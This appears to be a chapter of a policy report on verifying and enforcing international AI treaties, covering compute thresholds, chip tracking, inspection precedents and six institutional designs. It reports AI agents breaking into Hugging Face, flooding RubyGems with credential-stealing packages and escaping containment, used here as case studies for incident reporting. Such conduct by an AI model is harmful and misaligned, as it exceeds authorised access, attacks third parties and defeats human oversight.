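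*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests checking a company's procedures through interviews, reviews of documents and training records, and possibly reviews of code. These methods can establish that a rule exists and that staff know about it, but detecting a company that is actively deceiving its auditors takes much more. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a four-level scale for AI audits whose top level includes short-notice visits and continuous monitoring. The researchers who devised the scale say its highest levels are not yet feasible.

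Inspectors can check an incident report most easily when the incident affected another organization. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an inspector could have asked both companies for records and compared them, much as the OPCW compares exporters' and importers' figures. For an incident inside a developer's own network, inspectors would have only the developer's records.

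### How many chips a large training run needs

Suppose a treaty requires companies to declare any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. An Nvidia H200 chip running at 40% of its maximum speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second.

1. The run needs 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.
2. A day has 86,400 seconds, so this is about 2.9 million chip-days.
3. Spread over 100 days, the work needs about 29,000 chips.

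The developer could also use 58,000 chips for 50 days, or 10,000 chips for 289 days, so an inspector has to know both how many chips there were and how long they ran.

The total also depends on how efficiently the chips are used. If only 30% of capacity did useful work, the same 29,000 chips would perform about 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, which is below the threshold. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and days could not tell which of these runs had taken place. Inspectors could therefore use hardware counts to detect a declaration that is wrong by a factor of ten, but not to resolve a close case.

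### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a model that takes 29,000 chips for 100 days today would take about 9,600 chips in one year and 1,100 in three. At the high end, it would take fewer than 500 within a year. This range is too wide for negotiators to sensibly write a timetable of reductions into a treaty.

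Developers also improve models after the main training run by giving them tools, better prompts and software that lets them work through a task in steps. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an informal estimate by Anthropic that these methods added a further threefold gain a year. Together with the lowest estimate for training, that gives a ninefold fall each year. Some of these gains need no new training. Daley notes that reasoning models can gain new abilities by using more computing power when they answer. A developer can also train a smaller model on a larger one's output, which Ansari lists among the ways to improve a model while staying under a threshold.

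Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs has been doubling about every six months, according to Ansari. A fixed threshold therefore catches more and more ordinary models while missing efficient ones that may be just as dangerous. It still works fairly well as a warning that someone is training a model larger than any before. It is much worse at stopping a known dangerous ability from spreading to smaller developers, because they need fewer chips each year to reproduce it.

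### Finding the chips

Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They expect further work could trace many of the others, leaving around a million unaccounted for. If each were as fast as an H200, these chips could in principle do more than 30 of the runs in the example at once, although they are probably scattered among many owners.

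Satellites can spot large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test, a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this limit comes from a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also say that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

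By that standard, a site with 29,000 chips should be visible unless its owner hides it. A site with 1,000 chips probably would not be visible, but it could perform 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, in about 290 days.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that an early nuclear inspection system built around declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones. After Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections, states gave inspectors stronger powers. The strongest later systems have had no known major failure, but they have faced only a few known attempts to cheat.

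After inspectors count the chips, location signals could help keep track of them. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that this can rule out a distant country without revealing the exact site or the data on the chip.

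CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged in its September 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips* that the most robust and feasible approach is to use such signals, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It also found that the signals have significant shortcomings, which it thinks have had too little attention. One weakness is that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the secret key it uses to prove its identity. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by features of its hardware instead. Their method identified up to 100% of chips correctly, but only in small-scale tests.

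Some chip tracking has already begun. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that cloud companies outside the United States must use its location tool if they rent out its chips (Stanciuc 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of Epoch AI's figure for the world total. Its records support audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, so one government will get evidence that a treaty body would also need.

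### Checking what the chips did

Knowing a chip's location does not reveal what it computed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four questions:

- Did the declared work really produce the declared model?
- Do the model, its data and its code pass the required tests?
- Does the declared work account for everything that known data centres did?
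- Are there any hidden data centres?

They propose six largely independent sources of evidence for projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

| Source | What it could establish | Readiness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which code, data and models a chip used | Basic versions are common; treaty use needs research | Rival states must trust the chip's supplier |
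| Taps on the links between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Needs development; could fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether total activity fits the declared work | Needs development; could fit existing chips | Probably needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Breaches that staff know about | Nearly ready | Few people may know, and they may stay loyal |
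| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Nearly ready | People can lie |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | In use for other treaties | Other countries can't easily check it |

Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually become confident in such a system, but they expect that cheats could get round the technical methods until researchers substantially improve them. The three methods that rely on people could provide some assurance much sooner. The Senate has already taken a small step in that direction in export control by unanimously passing a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports (Senator Warner's office, 2026, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*).

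Scher and Thiergart (2024) likewise conclude, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, that most of the methods they examine need years of research, but that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately. To check how a site uses its chips, they suggest compute accounting, which resembles the mass balance at a chemical plant.

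Suppose a data centre has 29,000 chips and an inspector reviews 100 days of work, or 2.9 million chip-days. The operator declares 1.7 million chip-days spent answering users' questions and one million spent on small training runs. The inspector reruns a sample of this work on a computer that both sides trust, and the results match. The remaining 200,000 chip-days could have performed only about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, far too few for a secret training run of 10²⁶ operations. This conclusion depends on how well the sample represents the declared work, and the two governments must first agree on which computer to use.

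Another option is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a slow link to the outside. The group could still be used to answer users' questions, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. An inspector would have to check the wiring but would not need to see any code.

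*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors would not have to monitor every chip. Somebody would still have to analyse the recording to decide whether the site had complied.

Meters built into the chips would give more direct evidence but would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough of the new chips are in use, for a total of at least five and a half years. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, it would have fallen more than 400-fold by then, and the meters would have to detect far smaller runs than negotiators have in mind today.

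### Who inspected under earlier treaties

Researchers at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre have a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used it during a two-day research event in April 2026 and published their results that June in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* They sorted inspectors into three types: states that inspect each other, a new body created by the treaty, and an existing body that takes on the work.

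In two-party treaties, the states inspected each other in 95% of cases. In treaties with more members, an international body supplied the inspectors in 47.4% of cases, compared with 4.9% in two-party treaties. International inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. All ten clauses protecting a state's own surveillance, for example by satellite, were in two-party treaties.

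The researchers conclude that an AI treaty with many members should have its own inspectorate and rely mainly on continuous monitoring. The data support this only moderately. More than half of the mechanisms in the larger treaties did not use international inspectors. The percentages would fit 18 of 38 mechanisms in larger treaties and three of 61 in two-party ones, so the finding on remote monitoring probably depends on a few organisations, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The counts also cover only what negotiators chose, so they don't measure how well the mechanisms worked.

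Andersson Sundén and colleagues identify three places where the comparison with AI fails:

- **Dual use:** sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.
- **Pay:** inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.
- **Speed:** chemical inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work, but AI abilities change every six to 24 months.

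OPCW inspectors spend much of their time on chemicals with ordinary uses, such as triethanolamine, so dual use is a smaller difference between chemical and AI inspections than it first appears. The greater difference is that a laboratory can determine whether a sample contains sarin, but no test can determine as definitely whether a model is dangerous.

### When permitted and forbidden work look alike

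Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists whose work Daley applies to AI, have a theory of when this kind of ambiguity prevents an agreement. It depends on how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armed forces and industry use it. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, but if the technology is widely used, closer access exposes secrets unrelated to the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe argue that arms control is hardest when both problems occur together.

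A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need to look closely. But they learn little there about the rest of a country's armed forces, and most governments have accepted the visits. Inspecting warships would reveal more, because navies depend on them, but warships are easy to recognise, so the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s did without inspectors. Anti-satellite weapons are hard to identify, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Inspecting them could also reveal a lot, because by the 1970s satellites served much of the military and the economy. American and Soviet negotiators tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit such weapons.

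Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to have both problems too, so they think limits on military AI will be practically impossible to verify. They suggest that states agree on how to behave rather than on what they may possess.

Their argument is weaker against a rule that covers every large training run, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would measure only the run's size, so they would not have to separate military from civilian work. Daley also points out that a large computing cluster is a conspicuous industrial site and so easier to monitor than biotechnology. But this advantage depends on the compute threshold. As smaller runs become dangerous, inspectors will have to judge what a model can do, and its permitted and forbidden uses will again look alike.

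Secrecy is a problem even for a rule about size, since the same cluster may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Daley describes a cycle that can result: a government that fears spying restricts the data it shares, the other side becomes less certain and asks for more access, and the fear of spying grows. Better AI adds to the problem because a rival could store harmless-looking records and extract more from them later.

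Technical progress can't settle how much doubt about compliance is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements. The treaty they signed that year didn't ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

### Could managed access protect weights and methods?

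Managed access lets a chemical firm cover a control screen while inspectors sample the product. Similarly, an AI developer could keep a model's weights on its own computers while inspectors sent the model questions and recorded its answers. A short code calculated from the weights file could show that the inspectors had tested the same model the company released.

Scher and Thiergart suggest running such tests in a protected part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. Neither side would see the other's secrets, so the developer could not study the test questions in advance. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions soon, but warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government.

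Training methods are harder to protect. To confirm how a company trained a model, inspectors need evidence from its logs, code or data, which also contain the methods. A trusted computer could examine this evidence and report only whether the company had complied. Daley's general requirement, "filterability", is that monitoring should separate the information needed to judge compliance from everything else, and that the company should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks of other information in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work for a whole inspection system facing a hostile state.

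A leak could also do more damage than at a chemical plant, because a thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product, while a competitor that learns about a catalyst must still build a factory. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and that nuclear states accepted some risk from having inspectors near sensitive information. Those inspectors, however, could not copy a missile and take it with them. Managed access could probably protect weights if inspectors never handled them, but checking training methods would require either better tools or accepting some leakage.

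### Recruiting inspectors and keeping tests current

The OPCW has about 100 inspectors. If an AI treaty body paid 100 inspectors $500,000 each, the low end of what senior engineers may earn, it would spend $50 million a year on salaries alone, roughly half the OPCW's annual budget.

Most inspectors would not need such salaries. Technicians can count chips and check seals, and auditors can compare logs with electricity bills. A small group of specialists would have to design the model tests and interpret the results. The body could borrow some of them from universities or government testing institutes. But the best candidates may own shares in a developer or hope to work for one, so the body would need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

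The OPCW also generally limits its staff to seven years of service, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say it already loses expertise as a result. Choosing a limit is harder for AI, because an inspector who left a laboratory seven years ago may not understand current training methods, but one who joined the inspectorate last month won't know how a particular company keeps its records.

Tests of models will go out of date faster than the inspectors' other methods. If states took as long to approve a list of AI tests as they take to change the chemical schedules, developers could replace the models the tests were written for before the list took effect. Scher and Thiergart write that the science of evaluation is still at an early stage, so even a new test may miss a dangerous ability. Chip counts and power readings will stay useful for much longer, although inspectors will have to keep revising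 the number of chips they treat as a concern.

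## Which designs could work for frontier AI

Inspectors can count chips or test a model only if a law or contract gives them the right to, and their findings matter only if somebody can act on them. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed several treaties and agencies to provide this. Most use one or more of six designs:

1. national law in each member state, with an international inspectorate
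2. certification of whole jurisdictions, with trade limits for those that fail
3. quotas on compute
4. conditions attached to the supply of chips
5. contracts between developers and an international body
6. direct power over developers for an international body.

Two cases show how the designs differ. The first happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the second, which is hypothetical, a developer moves its training to a state outside the treaty.

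### National law with an international inspectorate

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty with a compute threshold, above which auditors would check a developer's model, security and management. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models in countries such as the United Kingdom and Japan, would oversee the audits. The institutes could pause development if they judged the risks unacceptable.

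An institute in London has no power to stop a training run in California, so each member state would need a law that gives effect to the network's decisions. Members would also have to agree on what evidence justifies a pause, which Scholefield and colleagues describe as disputed. The researcher Luca Righetti points out that a model can do well on a biology test without being able to help a beginner make a weapon. He wants tests that would convince sceptical officials, such as a randomised trial with non-experts. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make developers supply "affirmative evidence of safety".

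Under Righetti's approach, a developer could continue while officials spent months on a trial. The developer might have to stop under Miotti and Wasil's stricter test, because nobody knows how to produce the evidence it requires. The UK's institute has said that evaluations can't yet certify that a system is safe. A treaty could apply the stricter test only to models larger than any before.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out a gradual route to a similar system. Developers would first have to notify their government of planned frontier training runs, and later submit risk assessments or even get advance approval. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national rules. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it would also help its members share the technology's benefits.

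Belfield expects such a system to deal with only five to ten large companies, because he assumes that better models will keep needing more compute. He accepts that large efficiency gains would weaken his case. On current estimates, the compute needed for a given ability falls at least threefold a year, so this is a real weakness.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue more confidently in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Their claim is easier to accept for chip counts than for training methods.

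### Certified jurisdictions

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify states rather than companies. It would check whether a country's laws and regulators met common standards for civilian AI. Certified states would refuse AI products from uncertified ones and stop sending them AI chips.

Aviation has a similar system. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines. The United States also makes its own assessments, and airlines from a country that fails one cannot add US routes.

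Certification would protect company secrets well, because only the developer's own regulator would need to see them. But a state can have good laws without enforcing them, as the Republic of Congo did when it joined the Kimberley Process, the certification scheme for diamonds. So the organisation would need to accompany some national inspections as well as read the rules. A ban on products from uncertified states might also need a waiver from the World Trade Organization, as the Kimberley Process did.

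### Quotas on compute

The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, comes with *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its limits are far below what developers use today:

- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** no one may train a model. For further training of an existing model, the limit is 10²³.
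- **From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP:** states must report each run in advance and supply the training code. A new agency can refuse the run or pause it.
- **Below 10²² FLOP:** developers need no approval.

Belfield puts the compute used to train GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 20 times the draft's limit. The treaty would therefore stop developers from repeating training runs of that size, as well as from attempting larger ones.

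Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a declared site within 120 days. At 40% of their maximum speed, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to perform 10²² operations, six months for 10²³ and five years for 10²⁴. The owner of an undeclared cluster of the permitted size could therefore exceed the limit on further training in six months, but could hardly train a large new model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both authors work, published a fuller model agreement in November 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary*.

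A limit on each training run does not limit the number of runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting the supply of computing power as well. Its "pause button" combines quotas on chip production with export controls, a global chip registry and hardware that blocks large training runs. The production quotas most closely resemble the Montreal Protocol, since only a few factories make the chips. Dividing up the quotas would be harder than it was for CFCs. The United States gave companies CFC allowances based on their past business, but American export controls have kept China short of the best chips, so it would be unlikely to accept quotas based on past use.

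Researchers also disagree widely about where to set the compute limit. Scholefield and colleagues list proposals ranging from 10²¹ FLOP (Miotti and Wasil) to 10²⁵ FLOP (the campaign group PauseAI), with Trager and colleagues at 10²⁴ FLOP. A single H200 chip could perform 10²¹ operations in about a month, so the lowest threshold would affect universities and hobbyists.

### Conditions attached to chips

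Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import advanced chips only if the International AI Agency had certified its rules for frontier developers. Each chip would have a unique number in a registry, and auditors would randomly check who held it. Belfield argues that suppliers have more control in the AI chip trade than in the nuclear trade. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each nuclear item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

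Limits on chip exports give chip suppliers strong leverage over importing countries but little over the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. The Netherlands could in theory put pressure on Washington, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the Netherlands would risk a great deal, including ASML's access to American parts it needs. Trade limits on AI products could put more pressure on the United States, because American developers want foreign customers.

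Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* reported that the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains in November 2026. The declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. A group like this could one day attach safety conditions to chips, but so far this one focuses on protecting technology.

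### Contracts with an international body

None of these proposals relies mainly on contracts, though some developers have asked for a body that could sign them. In June 2026 OpenAI called for an international organisation that would make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog*. A contract with such a body could oblige the developers that support it to report incidents, admit evaluators and pause when asked.

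The body would need to offer developers something in return for signing. It might offer protection from fines for incidents that a developer reports promptly, or a safety certificate that many national regulators accept. Flu vaccine makers sign agreements with the World Health Organization because they want virus samples, but AI developers have no equally obvious need.

Belfield's fourth institution would offer much more. The United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training runs together at highly secure sites, and participating companies would get access to the chips. This would attract developers if training became too expensive for any one of them. So far the leading developers have raised the money themselves.

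### Direct power and a joint laboratory

The European Commission already has direct power over developers that sell in the EU. Some proposals would go further by putting the riskiest work in a single international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues describe a plan by Tolga Bilge in which only a joint laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and no one, including that laboratory, could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

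*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* argues that states should again consider an international monopoly, as many scholars and officials did for nuclear technology after the Second World War. Monitoring could be less invasive because inspectors would only have to confirm that nobody else was running a large training cluster, without judging what each developer was doing. However, states might lose some sovereignty.

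The nuclear precedent for a joint AI laboratory failed. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union refused. A joint AI laboratory would depend on the leading companies handing over their most valuable work. It would also be a single target for thieves, and whoever controlled it would have enormous power.

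### The six designs compared

The first table covers whom each design reaches and who can act against a developer.

| Design | Whom it covers | Who may enter | Who can penalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| National law and inspectorate | Developers in member states | National and international inspectors | The developer's home state |
| Certified jurisdictions | States, and developers through them | The home state's inspectors; auditors visit the regulator | The home state; other members, by closing their markets |
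| Compute quotas | Anyone in a member state with a large cluster | International inspectors, at declared data centres | The home state; the agency can halt a run |
| Chip conditions | Buyers of advanced chips | The supplier state's auditors, if the host state agrees | Supplier states, by stopping deliveries |
| Contracts | Developers that sign | Evaluators that the contract names | The body, by withdrawing benefits |
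| Direct power | Developers in member states | The body's own inspectors | The body |

The second covers secrets, changes to the rules and departures.

| Design | What protects secrets | How fast rules can change | What happens after an exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| National law and inspectorate | Managed access | Months or years, since national laws must follow | International visits stop; national law may continue |
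| Certified jurisdictions | Only the home regulator sees them | Months or years | The state's developers lose markets |
| Compute quotas | Supervised, logged access to data | At once in an emergency, under the draft treaty | The state keeps its chips and loses new ones |
| Chip conditions | Auditors count chips and need not see models | Weeks or months, by regulation | The state keeps its chips and loses new ones |
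| Contracts | Confidentiality clauses | When both sides agree, or at renewal | The developer loses the benefits |
| Direct power | The body's secrecy rules | Weeks or months, by the body's decision | The body's power ends |

Rules change fastest where the fewest people have to agree. Under the book's draft treaty, the agency's director-general could change a compute threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a council of 15 states approved it. If the council could not agree within 24 hours, a simple majority would decide. By contrast, the addition of Novichok agents to the chemical schedules took effect about 20 months after the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed it in October 2018.

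Even if the agency can change the compute threshold quickly, it still needs a way to choose the new one. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest basing changes on broad tests of ability. For example, if a model matched an earlier one's results using half the compute, the agency could halve the threshold. The method depends on good tests, so they recommend a large safety margin until those exist. A government might also object if an official in another country could ban its companies' work overnight, even for 30 days.

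### Who would investigate the Hugging Face break-in?

OpenAI disclosed the July 2026 break-in to the public and to the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees AI. EU law may not have clearly required the company to tell the AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers serious harm to property, but "property" here appears to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the definition, but the guidelines do not bind companies or courts.

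An internal model that OpenAI did not plan to release was mainly responsible for the break-in, and the Act may not cover such models. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, while the incident was under way. LawAI considers Sol's involvement the more natural basis for a duty to report, and argues that the report then also had to cover the internal model. If only the internal model had taken part, OpenAI might have had no duty to report.

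OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The company also has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

If the United States had joined a treaty, the six designs would have handled the Hugging Face break-in like this:

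| Design | Who must report, and to whom | Who may investigate |
|---|---|---|
| National law and inspectorate | OpenAI to an American regulator, which tells the inspectorate | The regulator, and inspectors if the treaty covers incidents |
| Certified jurisdictions | OpenAI to an American regulator | The regulator; the certifying body reviews its work |
| Compute quotas | Nobody, unless a training run broke a limit | The agency, but only into the use of compute |
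| Chip conditions | OpenAI to the supplier state, if a licence requires it | The supplier state, here the United States itself |
| Contracts | OpenAI to the international body | Evaluators at OpenAI, but not at Hugging Face without its consent |
| Direct power | OpenAI to the international body | The body's own inspectors |

Compute quotas do worst because the danger came from what the agents did rather than from the size of a training run. The draft treaty might have prevented the incident by banning the models involved, but a smaller model could cause a similar one. Even a reporting duty with a compute threshold might not have applied. According to LawAI, public data do not show whether OpenAI's internal model exceeded the 10²⁶ operations at which California's law applies.

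An AI treaty could copy several changes that LawAI recommends to that law. Developers would have to report autonomous cyberattacks, thefts of an unreleased model's weights and cases where a model got around its controls, even if no one was harmed. The duty would cover all of a developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training. The state could demand records and testimony and bring in outside experts, and developers would have to keep evidence for five years.

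These rules would work best with national law and an inspectorate, or with direct power, because both designs can give investigators a legal right to records. The rules should also cover government testers. According to LawAI, the UK's AI Security Institute was one of four organisations that disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents in summer 2026. An international inspectorate that ran dangerous tests could have similar failures, and a separate body would have to investigate them.

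### When a developer trains abroad

Suppose an American developer moves a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP to a country that has not joined the treaty. The run needs about 29,000 H200 chips for 100 days.

If the United States has joined the treaty, it can still regulate an American AI company that moves its data centre to another country, because international law lets a state make rules for its own companies' work abroad. It can demand reports from managers in California and fine the parent company. But neither the United States nor the treaty body can send inspectors to the foreign data centre without the host country's consent. If the company also moves its headquarters, it is no longer an American company, and the United States has much less power over it.

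Certified jurisdictions would stop the developer from selling the model in member states. This is a strong penalty for a company that depends on sales, but a weak one if the company mainly uses the model itself, for example to do AI research. Regulators would also have to know where a model came from, because the developer could use the original model's outputs to train a smaller model in a member state and sell that instead, much as a Russian diamond becomes an Indian product once it is cut in India.

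A developer could also offer different versions in different places. Just Security reports that after xAI's model Grok produced sexualised deepfakes, the company blocked them only where they were illegal. The publication described this as doing the minimum in each country without a common standard. A ban on unsafe products in Europe would not necessarily change how a developer trains models elsewhere.

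Under compute quotas, a training run that moved outside the treaty would no longer count towards the members' total compute but would add just as much to the world's. The book's draft treaty tries to prevent this by denying AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-parties. Conditions on chip supply would do the same, but they are much better at stopping new data centres than at shutting existing ones. A country that had imported 29,000 chips before leaving the treaty could run them for years.

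Al Ramiah and colleagues list offline licensing as one way round this problem. A chip would need a new digital licence from time to time to keep working, so suppliers could stop renewing licences for a country that left. Current chips would not have this feature, and buyers might be reluctant to build an economy on chips that a foreign government can switch off.

A contract could forbid the developer to train in non-member states, but the developer could leave the contract if it valued the move more than the benefits. An international body with direct power over companies would have the same gap as national law. It could fine the company's offices in member states, as the EU can, but could not send its officials into a data centre in a non-member state.

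Smaller training runs are easier to relocate. Belfield estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030, about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, would need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power. Only a few countries could host a run that large, but many could host a cluster of 29,000 chips, and a cluster of that size will train better models each year.

### The objection that Washington and Beijing will refuse

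The United States and China are home to most frontier developers, and neither signed the Call for Control. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that the United States did not sign because it can regulate its own companies and so has no incentive to limit them by treaty. It argues that China did not sign because Beijing cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

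The first reason overlooks what the United States might gain. American law can't restrain Chinese developers, but a treaty might. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each state. Whether this is right depends on what each government wants most. If both would rather slow down together than win a dangerous race, the main obstacle is mistrust, and inspections can help. If either would rather win, it has a reason to cheat, and inspections would have to be good enough to make cheating fail.

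President Trump's comment in September that "we're leading" sounds like the second case. The US and China did hold talks on AI that month, but the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, had warned beforehand not to expect a treaty. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a busy few weeks of diplomacy in 2026, including a UN meeting in Geneva for all 193 member states.

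China's objection is narrower, and some designs avoid it. Certification leaves weights with the national regulator, and inspectors can count chips without seeing a model. China also proposed a new international AI organisation in 2025, and China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reported that an agreement was signed in July. But supporting an organisation is a much smaller step than admitting inspectors.

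Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. The Hugging Face break-in led to lawsuits, pledges and calls for an institution, but not to treaty negotiations, so it might take a much worse event. Rules that governments write in the weeks after a disaster may be poor, which is a good reason to prepare a treaty text and train inspectors in advance.

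### Military work

Governments might exempt their armed forces from any treaty on frontier AI. Euratom's safeguards and the EU's AI Act both have military exemptions, and Trager and colleagues limited their plan to civilian AI because they expected military arms control to be slower and harder. With such an exemption, a developer could avoid inspection by carrying out a training run under a defence contract.

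*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. This is a serious objection to compute quotas, especially the book's draft treaty, which would bind governments as well as companies. In November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Neither side explained how this would work, and the agreement covers the military use of AI, not its training.

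A narrower exemption would leave less room for abuse. The treaty could cover every training run by a private company, whoever the customer was, and exempt only government sites. Each state could declare how many chips it kept for exempt work without saying what it used them for. Inspectors could then at least check that the exempt chips and all the others added up to the country's known supply. An ambitious military programme would remain outside the treaty, so this design would reduce the risk of accidents at companies more than the risk of an arms race.

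### States that are determined to cheat

An "IAEA for AI" is the most commonly proposed model, but Wasil and colleagues found in their study of security agreements that both the IAEA and the chemical weapons body struggled against determined states. North Korea refused an IAEA request in 1993 to inspect two suspected nuclear waste sites, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any action. An AI agency with the same arrangement could be weakest against those two countries, which matter most for frontier AI.

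The book's draft treaty gives the five permanent members of the UN Security Council one vote each in its own council, and no veto. But a challenge inspection would need a majority, or eight votes if all 15 members take part. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. The draft would therefore make it harder for one state that suspects a violation to start an inspection, even though the draft's purpose is far stricter.

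An agency could still be useful against companies despite these failures. A developer in a state that enforces the treaty is much less able to hide a breach than North Korea was, and its employees can report one. An agency can also warn other governments of a breach it cannot stop.

Whether that is enough depends on how dangerous one expects a single violation to be. The annotations to the draft treaty credit the nuclear treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, even though four countries acquired weapons outside it. But they compare the danger of even one superintelligence to that of a mass nuclear exchange, and MIRI expects catastrophe if anyone, anywhere, builds a superhuman AI with present methods. On that view, a treaty would fail if it caught only nine out of ten violators. People who worry more about cyberattacks, accidents and careless companies could reasonably consider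 the same treaty a great success.

### Designs that could start without both powers

A system of certified jurisdictions could begin with the states that signed the Call for Control, since they include the EU's largest economy and several other big markets. They could recognise each other's rules and refuse models from states without adequate oversight. American developers would then have a reason to ask Washington to join, as chemical exporters did in 1997. But if the United States still refused, the members would have to give up many of the best models, and their own businesses would object. Expecting this, developers might not believe that the members would refuse their models.

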